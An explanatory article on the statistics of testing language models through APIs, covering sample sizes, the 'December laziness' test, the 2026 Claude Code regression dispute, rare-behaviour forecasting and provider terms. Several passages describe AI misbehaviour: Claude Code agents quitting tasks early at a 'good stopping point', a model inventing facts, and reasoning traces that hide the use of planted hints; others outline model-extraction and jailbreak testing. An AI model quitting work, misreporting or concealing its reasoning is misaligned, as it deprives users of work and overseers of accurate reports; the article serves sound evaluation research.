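The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the probability of detecting a real difference, at 80%. Telling a 70% success rate from an 80% one requires *n* = 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 runs per model. The test would miss that difference about four times in five with only 50 runs per model. Telling 75% from 80% takes about 1,100 runs per model.

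Giving both models the same questions can make the test much cheaper. Suppose that on 100 questions, models A and B are both right on 65 and both wrong on 15. Only B is right on another 15, and only A is right on the last 5. B scores 80% and A 70%. If the tester treats these as two unrelated scores, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from −2 to +22 points, so A could be better. A paired analysis takes the difference on each question, so the 80 questions where the models tied add no noise. The interval then runs from +1.5 to +18.5 points. With this much agreement, detecting the gap with 80% power takes about 150 questions instead of 290.

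Miller recommends paired analysis whenever possible, but his worked example understates the benefit. For two models with equally variable scores and a correlation of 0.5, he says pairing reduces the variance by a third, but his own formula gives a reduction of half. His estimate that a test needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference should therefore be about 730. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary paired intervals are also too narrow for small tests, and they provide code for a Bayesian version.

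### Repeating a prompt or writing another

The calculations so far treat every run as independent. Ten runs of one prompt aren't independent evidence about prompts in general, because if the prompt happens to be easy, all ten will probably succeed. For *P* prompts run *K* times each:

*variance of the mean = between-prompt variance / P + within-prompt variance / (P × K)*

The between-prompt variance measures how much the success rate differs from one prompt to another, and the within-prompt variance how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. With variances of 0.16 and 0.08, which fit a model that succeeds 60% of the time overall, 100 calls give:

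| How the tester spends 100 calls | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 prompts, once each | 0.05 |
| 10 prompts, ten times each | 0.13 |
| 1 prompt, 100 times | 0.40 |

If a tester with ten prompts treats all 100 results as independent, the standard formula also gives a standard error of 0.05 here. The published margin would then be about 10 percentage points either way, when it should be about 25. More repeats would hardly help, because the standard error can't fall below 0.126 with only ten prompts.

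Repeats are still worthwhile when good prompts are hard to write. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, running each question twice reduces the variance by a third and running it four times halves it, but no number of repeats removes more than two thirds. Repeats also show whether a model that scores 60% on ten prompts always solves the same six or solves each prompt 60% of the time. Trying again after a wrong answer makes sense only in the second case.

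The formula depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to know how a model handles ten tasks they do every week can leave out the between-prompt term, which reduces the standard error of the ten-by-ten test to 0.03. The term applies again if they generalise to other tasks.

Similar prompts also provide less information than the same number of dissimilar ones. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small maths model on school problems that a program generates from templates by changing details such as the numbers. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points on 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points on ten problems from each of ten templates. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were about 7 points either way in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

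A standard formula converts related problems into an equivalent number of unrelated ones. For *V* problems per source, where ρ is the correlation between results from the same source:

*equivalent number = total problems / [1 + (V − 1) × ρ]*

Qiu measured ρ at about 0.74 for the templates, so 100 problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Much less information is lost when problems from the same source have less in common. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

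### Testing until something turns up

More comparisons mean more chances of a false alarm, as with Castillo's 21 estimates. If a tester compares two equally good models on 20 separate tasks at the usual threshold of 0.05, there is a 64% chance that at least one task will show a "significant" difference. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025 here.

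Testers often lose count of their comparisons. Someone who finds no difference in accuracy may look at the length of the answers, then at only the hard questions, then at a reworded prompt. All of these count as comparisons, even if only the last one appears in the post. This is easy to deal with when using an API, because the tester can explore freely, write down the one difference that looks interesting, and test it again on new runs.

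Adding runs until the result looks good also raises the false-alarm rate. If a tester checks the p-value after every ten runs per model and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, the false-alarm rate over 100 runs is about 19%. This is tempting because another ten runs may take a minute and cost a few cents. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids the problem. A tester who wants to check ten times can instead use a threshold of 0.005 at each check.

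### The December claim

In late 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving simplified answers or refusing to finish tasks. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said it hadn't updated the model since 11 November. One theory was that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December. Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the theory through the API.

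Lynch asked GPT-4 Turbo to implement some machine learning without libraries. One system prompt told the model it was May and the other that it was December. In the results quoted by Willison (2023), Lynch collected 477 completions for each month, with mean lengths of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December. A t-test, the usual test for comparing two averages, gave a p-value below 0.00000023. BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* gives the lengths in characters, so the December answers were 212 characters shorter on average. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported the difference as 5% and called the theory "not proven".

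Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the t-test was invalid because the lengths of ChatGPT's answers don't follow a bell curve. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he used a test suited to such data and found no significant difference. But his replication also had a much smaller sample, which BestHub reports as 80 runs per month, with a p-value of about 0.089.

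The bell curve objection matters little at Lynch's sample size. A t-test needs the averages to follow a bell curve, and averages of 477 answers come close even if the individual lengths are quite skewed. When both groups are the same size and have a similar skew, most of the skew's effect cancels out. Skewed data might turn a p-value of 0.06 into 0.04, but is very unlikely to produce one below one in four million. A permutation test doesn't assume a bell curve, so running one on Lynch's data would remove the remaining doubt. The order of the runs could matter more. If a script collects all the May answers before the December ones, a change on the server in between can look like an effect of the month, so the script should alternate between the two months.

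The replication was too small to contradict Lynch's result. His p-value implies that the difference he found, 212 characters, was about 5.2 standard errors, so the individual lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. With that spread, 80 runs per month would detect a 212-character difference only about 56% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 140 runs per month. The replication's p-value of 0.089 would correspond to a difference of about 170 characters, which is closer to Lynch's result than to zero if December was again the shorter month.

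A small difference can be well established, and random variation between runs is a poor explanation for the one Lynch reported. Matei Zaharia, chief technology officer of Databricks, disagreed, telling CIO Dive that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance". But even if Lynch had compared all 66 pairs of months and reported only the most striking, the corrected p-value would be about 0.000015.

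The main weakness of Lynch's test was that it used only one prompt. For that prompt, the model probably did write less when told it was December, by between 130 and 290 characters on average. But the claim that spread online was about GPT-4 Turbo in general, and one prompt can't show how much the effect varies between tasks. Suppose the month has no effect on average, but changes the length for individual tasks with a standard deviation of 300 characters. A tester who picked one task would find a gap of at least 212 characters, in either direction, nearly half the time. With 477 runs per month, a gap that large would almost always be highly statistically significant.

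Lynch could have tested the general claim with about the same number of calls by running 95 coding tasks five times with each month and comparing the months within each task. Under the same assumption, this would reduce the standard error of the average effect from about 300 characters to about 50. It still wouldn't show whether the shorter code was worse or why the model was refusing tasks.

### Behaviours too rare to observe

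Companies serve so many requests that some behaviours matter even at rates too low for any of these tests to detect. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such behaviours from small samples. They first estimated how often each test prompt produces the behaviour. Because most of the risk often comes from a few prompts that are unusually likely to produce it, they then studied how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

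Let *Q(n)* be the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that, for large *n*:

*ln[−ln Q(n)] = c − k × ln n*

The constants *c* and *k* come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest-scoring test prompts. On that line, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln *Q* by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 produces the behaviour in more than 0.01% of answers, and one in 1,000 in more than 0.1%. Then −ln *Q* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 5.2 and then 3.9, so the forecast is that one prompt in 100,000 will produce the behaviour in more than about 2% of answers.

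Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error across all forecasts, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

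A paying customer would find this hard to copy. In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues used log probabilities to calculate the chance that a prompt would produce one specific harmful sentence. Without log probabilities, a tester has to estimate that chance by running each prompt many times. Running 1,000 prompts 100 times each takes 100,000 calls, which would cost $1,000 at one cent per call. The researchers suggest reducing this cost by dropping prompts early if they are unlikely to have one of the highest probabilities. They also ran a smaller experiment with repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct in three quarters of cases.

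Even repeated sampling fails for the rarest behaviours. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some prompts produce harmful answers only after 10,000 or more samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which would take between 300,000 and three billion ordinary runs to observe reliably. Its method breaks the event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if three steps each have a 1% probability given the step before, the event has a probability of one in a million.

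The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also depend on the tail keeping its shape beyond the data. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual prompts can change its slope. The researchers checked the forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test sample, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation.

The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts. A forecast based on a tester's own prompts could therefore be far too low for the prompts the public sends, even if the line fits the tester's data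 perfectly.

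## Inferring causes and internal properties from outputs

With enough runs, a tester can show that a model's answers have changed since last month. It takes more evidence to show that the model has lost an ability, and still more to show that the company caused the loss in a particular way, such as by cutting the time the model spends reasoning. A model can answer differently without losing any ability, and it can do worse work in a product because the company changed another part of that product.

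### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers, tested on 500 numbers, had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many users took this as proof that OpenAI had degraded the model.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that couldn't identify primes would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and 0% if it always answered "not prime". When they tried numbers that weren't prime, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The default answer had changed, but this evidence suggests that the March version had little ability to identify primes in the first place.

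The same study found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor traced much of the drop to formatting. The June version put marks at the start and end of its code, and the study's script didn't remove them before running the code.

Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and reported accuracy of 84% for the March version and 51% for the June version. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on this set, so the March version probably did have some ability to tell primes from non-primes. They attributed part of the drop to the June version working step by step less often when asked to. A different prompt might have reversed this change in behavior.

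### The complaint about Claude Code

A much larger dispute began in early April 2026, when Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, posted an analysis on Claude Code's GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the GitHub account to her. According to VentureBeat, the post made a vague complaint that Claude was getting worse more concrete.

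The analysis covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file, or running a command. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a public report, contains the same figures. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from the logs of the programmer Ben Vanik.

In the logs, Claude read 6.6 files per edit from January 30 to February 12 and 2.0 from March 8 to 23. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%, and Vanik interrupted it about six times as often per tool call.

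The report's explanation was that Claude was reasoning less. Claude Code began hiding the reasoning on March 5 and hid all of it by March 12, so users couldn't see the change. To estimate how much reasoning remained, the report used the length of the signature, a string of characters stored with each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks where the reasoning was still visible, the lengths of the signature and the text had a correlation of 0.97. Based on signature lengths, the report estimated that the typical block had shrunk by 67% by late February.

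Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned. He added that the local logs no longer stored the reasoning, so Claude might have mistaken the missing text for a lack of reasoning when it analysed them.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because the report already used signatures to estimate the length of the reasoning. According to McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the signature contains the encrypted reasoning and the visible text is only a summary, so the signature's length may well be the better measure. But the signature lengths support Cherny's main point. The estimated length of a typical block was 560 characters at the start of March and 600 after Claude Code had hidden all the thinking text, so whatever reduced the reasoning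 had happened earlier.

### Weaknesses in the logs

Part of the decline may come from a change in the work. In February Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March he began running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and his monthly requests rose from about 1,500 to 119,000. Unfamiliar projects or less closely supervised sessions could produce more bad edits even if the model stayed the same.

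Some of the requests may also have gone to a different model. About a quarter of the March requests came from subagents, helpers that Claude Code starts for side tasks. InfoQ (2026) describes complaints that Claude Code gave such tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expected, and that users could see this only in detailed logs.

The report has little data from the good period because Vanik had lost most of his January logs. Its percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the baseline, compared with 14,900 from March 8 to 23. The number of reads per edit also fell from 21.8 to 6.3 within the first two weeks, when nobody was complaining, so it varies a lot for other reasons.

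Vanik wrote a script to stop Claude from giving up early. It looked for phrases such as "good stopping point", and it fired 173 times after March 8 but never before. However, he had added each phrase in response to an incident, and the script may have never fired earlier simply because it didn't exist yet. Searching the older logs for the same phrases would have given a fair comparison, but the report doesn't mention such a search. The total of 173 is also unreliable, because the report's five categories of phrase add up to 149 and its daily counts add up to 176.

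The report's author, posting as noxa in the discussion under bcherny's reply, made the more specific accusation that Anthropic was varying the amount of reasoning with server load and had hidden the reasoning so that subscribers wouldn't notice. The supporting evidence was that typical signature lengths at different hours of the day differed by a factor of 2.6 before Anthropic hid the reasoning and 8.8 afterwards. But the larger figure depends on 1 a.m., an hour with only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50 blocks, the later factor is also 2.6.

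The large fall in reads per edit, and the changes in several other measures, suggest that Vanik was seeing a real problem. But these measures all describe Claude's behaviour, which can change without any loss of ability. To test whether Claude had lost an ability, he could have restored a project to its state in early February, given Claude Code a task it had completed then, and run it several times at the highest effort. One commenter under Cherny's reply wrote that setting the effort to max had ended the terrible sessions. If that was typical, Claude still had the ability.

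Other evidence that circulated in April was weaker. A post about the BridgeBench benchmark claimed that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. As BeInCrypto reported, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft noticed that the old score came from six tasks and the new one from thirty. On the six tasks included in both tests, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites the security company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks by Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5, a negligible difference.

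### Anthropic's three causes

On April 23 Anthropic acknowledged that users had been right about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three causes:

- On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. It instead kept clearing reasoning on every later turn, so Claude carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
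- On April 16 it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. It removed the instruction on April 20.

Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. Many readers also thought the announcement vindicated Laurenzo. The dates support only part of what she had posted, as this table of weekly figures from the logs shows.

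| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Model begins deciding how long to reason (February 9) |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Lower default effort (March 4), hiding begins (March 5) |
| March 9 | 2.2 | All reasoning hidden (March 12) |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Bug starts discarding reasoning (March 26) |
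| March 30 | 1.6 | Logs end (April 1) |

About three quarters of the fall from 6.3 to 1.6 had happened by the week of February 16, before any of Anthropic's three changes. The bug overlapped with only the last week of the logs, and the brevity instruction came two weeks after the logs ended. The lower default effort may not have applied either, because noxa said the problem persisted with effort set to max.

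Anthropic's account therefore supports the general complaint that Claude Code got worse in March, and the idea that this kind of work suffers when the model reasons less. It doesn't support the claims that the decline began in February or that hiding the reasoning contributed to it. The company also denies that it ever intentionally degrades its models. Nolan reports that many users still suspected a shortage of computing power, and Anthropic did admit that demand had strained its infrastructure. A shortage would give Anthropic a motive to ration reasoning, but it isn't evidence that the company did so.

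The February change has a plausible explanation that the April 23 post leaves out. In his first reply, Cherny said that Opus 4.6 had launched on February 9 with "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn. The report's baseline for the amount of reasoning ends on February 8, so the report may be comparing two different models as well as two ways of setting the amount of reasoning.

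Later the same day Cherny, again as bcherny, examined five sessions from a user who had complained of poor results at high effort. Claude produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off.

That is a good lead, but the user had picked those sessions because they went wrong. If Claude also skips reasoning on thousands of easy turns and gets them right, the lack of reasoning on the bad turns is weaker evidence that it caused the failures. Turning adaptive thinking off also had mixed results. One commenter reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent the sessions soon got similar failures.

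### Why an API test would have missed it

Anthropic said that the three changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API. Someone who sent the same thousand questions to Opus 4.6 through the API every day that spring would probably have found no change, and would have been right about the model. But they would have missed the changes that affected people using Claude Code.

All three causes were in the scaffold, which is the code, tools and instructions around the model. Claude Code sends an effort level with each request, while a tester's script sends its own or leaves the API's default in place. The brevity rule was in Claude Code's system prompt. The bug occurred only in long sessions left idle for over an hour, which a list of separate questions never reproduces.

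Testing the whole product can reveal such problems, but it makes their source hard to locate. MarginLab, for example, runs a coding benchmark through Claude Code every day. In early 2026, qwesr123 pointed out in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the benchmark showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% in a month. Either the model or the scaffold could account for a drop of that size. In Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, OpenAI's models did between 4% (GPT-5.4) and 25% (GPT-5) better in OpenAI's own coding tool than in a bare command line.

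Weeks before Anthropic's statement, users were trying to work out whether Claude Code or the model was at fault. One had used Claude models with a different coding tool since December, found them unusable in the past month, and concluded that Claude Code wasn't to blame. This user didn't say whether the other tool ran on a subscription or the API. Another commenter asked noxa whether anyone had run the same prompts in Claude Code on both a subscription and a paid API account. If Claude Code does equally badly on both, but the model does well without it, Claude Code is probably at fault. If only the subscription does badly, noxa's theory becomes much more plausible.

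Anthropic's own tests didn't catch the problems at first either. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Weeks of testing showed no harm from the brevity instruction. Anthropic found the harm only after the complaints, when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Detecting a drop that small reliably takes hundreds of questions.

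The three changes also affected different users at different times, so they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline even though the complaints had no single cause. A single fault could produce complaints that seemed unrelated. Anthropic believes the bug that discarded reasoning also made some users reach their usage limits sooner, because it prevented the servers from reusing earlier work.

### Three faults in September 2025

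Anthropic had a similar problem the year before, but that one affected the API. Users complained through August and early September 2025 that Claude's answers had become worse, and many suspected that the company was saving computing power. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the three bugs Anthropic eventually found. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, a misconfiguration corrupted the output of several models, and a fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs to run on a chip, interfered with how the system picked tokens.

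The corruption sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The routing error was much harder to detect. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on August 5 and 16% in the worst hour of August 31. At 0.8%, a tester who sent 100 independent requests had a 45% chance of never reaching a wrong server. Actual requests weren't independent, because someone whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Users could therefore accurately report very different experiences of the same week, from serious problems to none at all.

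In a passage Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explained that its evaluations missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept its engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

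Complaints from users were good evidence that something had changed, but didn't reliably show what. Anthropic says that demand and server load did not cause the problem. Without Anthropic's explanation, an outsider would have had trouble telling a routing error from a deliberate switch to a cheaper model, since either would make some answers worse for some users.

### One symptom, several causes

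A plausible explanation for a model's behaviour can be wrong. In 2022 users noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer every time to questions that should have many answers. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97. A well-known post on LessWrong wrongly attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. The explanation was plausible because such training rewards the safest answer.

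But OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002. It had trained the model to imitate examples written by people, along with model outputs that people had given the highest rating. The post now carries a correction, and its title no longer mentions RLHF. The repetitive answers were real, and log probabilities had measured them precisely. More measurements of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the error, because both kinds of training can make a model repetitive.

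Outputs can sometimes reveal a model's internal properties. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini worked out the hidden dimension of several OpenAI models through the API. The hidden dimension is the number of values a model uses to represent its state just before it picks a token. The model uses these values to calculate a score for every possible token. Because there are far more tokens than values, the scores can't all vary independently.

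Suppose a model has only two internal values, *a* and *b*, and three tokens with these scores:

*score 1 = a, score 2 = b, score 3 = a + b*

Whatever the prompt, the third score will be the sum of the other two. Someone who sees enough sets of scores can work out that each set is computed from only two numbers, without seeing *a* or *b*. Real models have thousands of internal values, but the principle is the same. Carlini and his colleagues spent less than $20 to find that two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder.

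A model's hidden dimension can be inferred from its outputs because a different dimension would have produced a different result, regardless of the model's training data or instructions. This depends on the model calculating its scores in a particular way, but nearly all language models do. There is no comparable basis for attributing repetitive answers to RLHF or careless edits to a shortage of computing power.

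### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model what happened is not a reliable way to find out. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the analyst Patrick Moorhead tried this with Claude in April 2026. Claude replied that Anthropic had made changes that reduced the default depth of reasoning "across all surfaces including claude.ai", but that talk of secret sabotage was overstated. A week later, Anthropic's list of affected products didn't include the claude.ai chat app.

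A model generates an answer about itself the same way it generates any other answer, by picking likely tokens. Which tokens are likely depends on its training text, most of which was written before the model existed, and on any search results or instructions in its context. A model trained on many ChatGPT conversations may therefore describe itself as ChatGPT. If the developer raises the effort setting or moves the model to different chips, its description of itself may not change to match.

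The report on Vanik's logs ends with "A Note from Claude", in which Claude asks Anthropic to give back its ability to think. Claude had read the logs, so it could count its own edits as well as anyone could, but it had no other access to what happened in February. Claude concedes in the note, "I cannot tell from the inside whether I am thinking deeply or not." That sentence isn't evidence about Claude's inner workings either, since Claude produced it the same way as the rest of the note.

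A model's written reasoning is a better source than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the reasoning can affect the final answer, but it is still incomplete. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers slipped hints into questions and checked that the models had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The absence of a hint from the reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored it.

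Testers can check whether a particular kind of self-report is informative. For example, they could run the same questions at low and at max effort, without telling the model the setting, and ask each time how hard it had worked. If the self-reports don't differ between settings, they are useless as a measure of effort.

The bill is a better guide to the amount of reasoning because it includes the hidden part. Vanik's logs average about 650 output tokens per request in February and 525 in March. If the logs recorded the full billed amounts, output per request fell by about a fifth. These totals don't show how much the reasoning fell, because the visible output and the mix of tasks also changed, and most of February came after the launch of adaptive thinking.

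### Evidence that would support a cause

The best evidence comes from an experiment that changes only one thing. Anthropic did this when it removed single lines from the system prompt, and users can do the same with any setting they control. To test the brevity rule, someone could save 30 projects partway through a task and have the model continue each one five times with the rule and five times without it, alternating between them. If the projects' own tests pass less often with the rule, the rule does harm.

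The effect of discarding earlier reasoning would have been nearly as easy to test, because Claude Code discarded it through an option in Anthropic's API. A tester could have continued the same long conversations with the earlier reasoning kept and with it cleared, and counted how often the model repeated itself in each case.

These experiments show that a change can cause a symptom. To show that it caused the symptom in March, the tester also needs evidence that the change happened then and reached the affected users. Comparing an old version of Claude Code with the current one, on the same day and with the same model, can help locate the cause. If the old version does better, the cause is in the software on the user's computer. If both do equally badly, the tester should look at the model, the servers, or settings that Anthropic controls remotely.

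Logs of ordinary use are a poor substitute for experiments, although they can suggest which experiment to run. The programmer shcv compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 over 518 of his own sessions, but only 10 of his 41 projects had used both models, so differences between the projects could easily look like differences between the models. His *Claude Code EAP Report* therefore labels the causal explanations as hypotheses.

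A tester who suspects a cause on the provider's servers can run experiments on an open-weight model that the provider's API doesn't allow. For example, a tester who thinks a company has started storing weights in fewer bits can run an open model at both precisions and see whether the lower one produces the same symptoms. Thinking Machines did something similar when it changed an open model's software so that batch size no longer affected the output, and the number of different answers to one prompt fell from 80 to one. Such a result establishes the mechanism only in the open model, so a change in Claude could still have a different cause.

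For that, the tester usually depends on the provider. Disclosure is most convincing when it gives dates, affected models and a mechanism that others can check, and when the company admits to something embarrassing. Anthropic's April post meets all these criteria, but the company has an obvious interest in the answer, and first accounts are often incomplete. In August 2025 Anthropic attributed a decline in Opus 4.1 to one faulty software rollout that lasted 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025). It was describing two bugs by September 9 and three by September 17.

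Anthropic (2026) also publishes a dated list of changes to Claude Code, so users can compare a decline in their own logs with what the company changed that week. The list helps with deliberate changes, such as a new default, but not with bugs Anthropic hasn't found yet. If a decline matches no entry, the user still has to work out whether the cause is a hidden fault, an unannounced change or harder tasks that week.

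## What providers let a paying customer test

Outside testers depend on the provider for permission as well as explanations. The contract that API customers accept allows almost every test described so far, including Castillo's pelican test and Lynch's comparison of May with December. The main exceptions are attempts to defeat a model's safeguards or to work out how the company built it. Some tests that the contract allows are still impossible because the API lacks a setting or doesn't return information that the tester would need.

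### What the payment buys

Paying for API access mainly gives customers the right to run tests with a script. Anthropic's consumer terms, which cover the Claude chat app, restrict automated access unless the customer has an API key or explicit permission. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, API customers own the answers they receive, so they can normally publish them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow "model evaluation and benchmarking".

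Payment can also protect secret test questions. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on what API customers send. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google doesn't use paid prompts to improve its products, but it does use prompts sent through the free quota, and human reviewers may read them. In Europe, the paid rules also cover free use. A tester outside Europe who wants to reuse a private set of questions should therefore pay, although customers can't check that a company keeps this promise.

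Google has two rules that testers may not expect. When Gemini uses Google Search to answer, customers may not "analyze" the results or learn from them, and may show them only to the person who asked. Publishing a benchmark of Gemini with search switched on could therefore break the terms. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow customers to test previews on its cloud service but not to disclose the output to third parties. Google exempts some models on one platform, including Gemini 3 Flash, so testers may want to check the list of exemptions before posting a transcript.

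### Tests that need permission

OpenAI's current policies, which took effect on November 20, 2026, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" but don't define the first phrase. It could cover sending ordinary messages to see how a model treats someone in distress, or it might cover only attacks on the safeguards. OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners, but that does little to help an individual work out whether a small test needs one.

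Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is clearer and forbids jailbreaking (getting a model to produce harmful output despite its safeguards) without Anthropic's authorisation. Google also forbids attempts to bypass its protective measures. Someone who accidentally triggers a filter during a chemistry test has less reason to worry, because Anthropic says that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

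These rules conflict with the usual advice to try several prompts before claiming that a model can't do something. If the task is dangerous, the provider forbids searching for a prompt that works. A customer can report that a model refused a harmful request 50 times, but can't measure how much effort it would take to get the model to comply.

All three companies restrict reverse engineering. Google forbids attempts to extract or replicate any part of its services, including a model's weights. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, since replaced, also prohibited "model extraction or stealing attacks" and attempts to discover a system's underlying components. Repeating Carlini's measurement of a model's hidden dimension would probably have broken that rule. Comparing the numbers that two endpoints return most often would have been less likely to break it, since this reveals only whether they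 behave alike.

The companies also forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. OpenAI's ban covers scores and rankings, even if the customer collected them for an evaluation. A tester who uses GPT-6 as an LLM judge can publish the resulting ranking but can't supply the scores to a rival developer as training data.

Testers who use a relay also have to check whether the provider permits it, because OpenAI now requires services that give others direct access to its models to get its approval, and Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale.

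### Identity checks, rate limits and bans

Anthropic can ask API customers to verify who they are and what they are doing. In April 2026 it was introducing identity checks for certain uses and capabilities, according to the copies of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). Anthropic said the checks help prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. In April 2025, OpenAI started asking API customers for government identification before they could use some advanced models.

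These checks make it harder for one person to run many fraudulent accounts. They also exclude people who can't or won't provide the documents, and end the tester's anonymity. A provider that knows which account belongs to a critic could treat it differently, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that any provider does so.

Governments sometimes decide who has access. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 after the Trump administration declared the company's most advanced models a security risk and barred all non-US users.

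Rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens a customer can send in a given time, are a smaller obstacle. At 50 requests a minute, a test with 3,000 runs takes an hour. The limits matter more for long prompts and for tests that must finish before the provider updates its software.

Losing an account is more serious, particularly for a programmer who also uses it for work. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 690,000 in the first half (Anthropic, 2025). Users filed 52,000 appeals in the second half, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number appealed. These figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how often testers lose their accounts. The low reversal rate is weak evidence that the bans were correct, because Anthropic reviews its own decisions.

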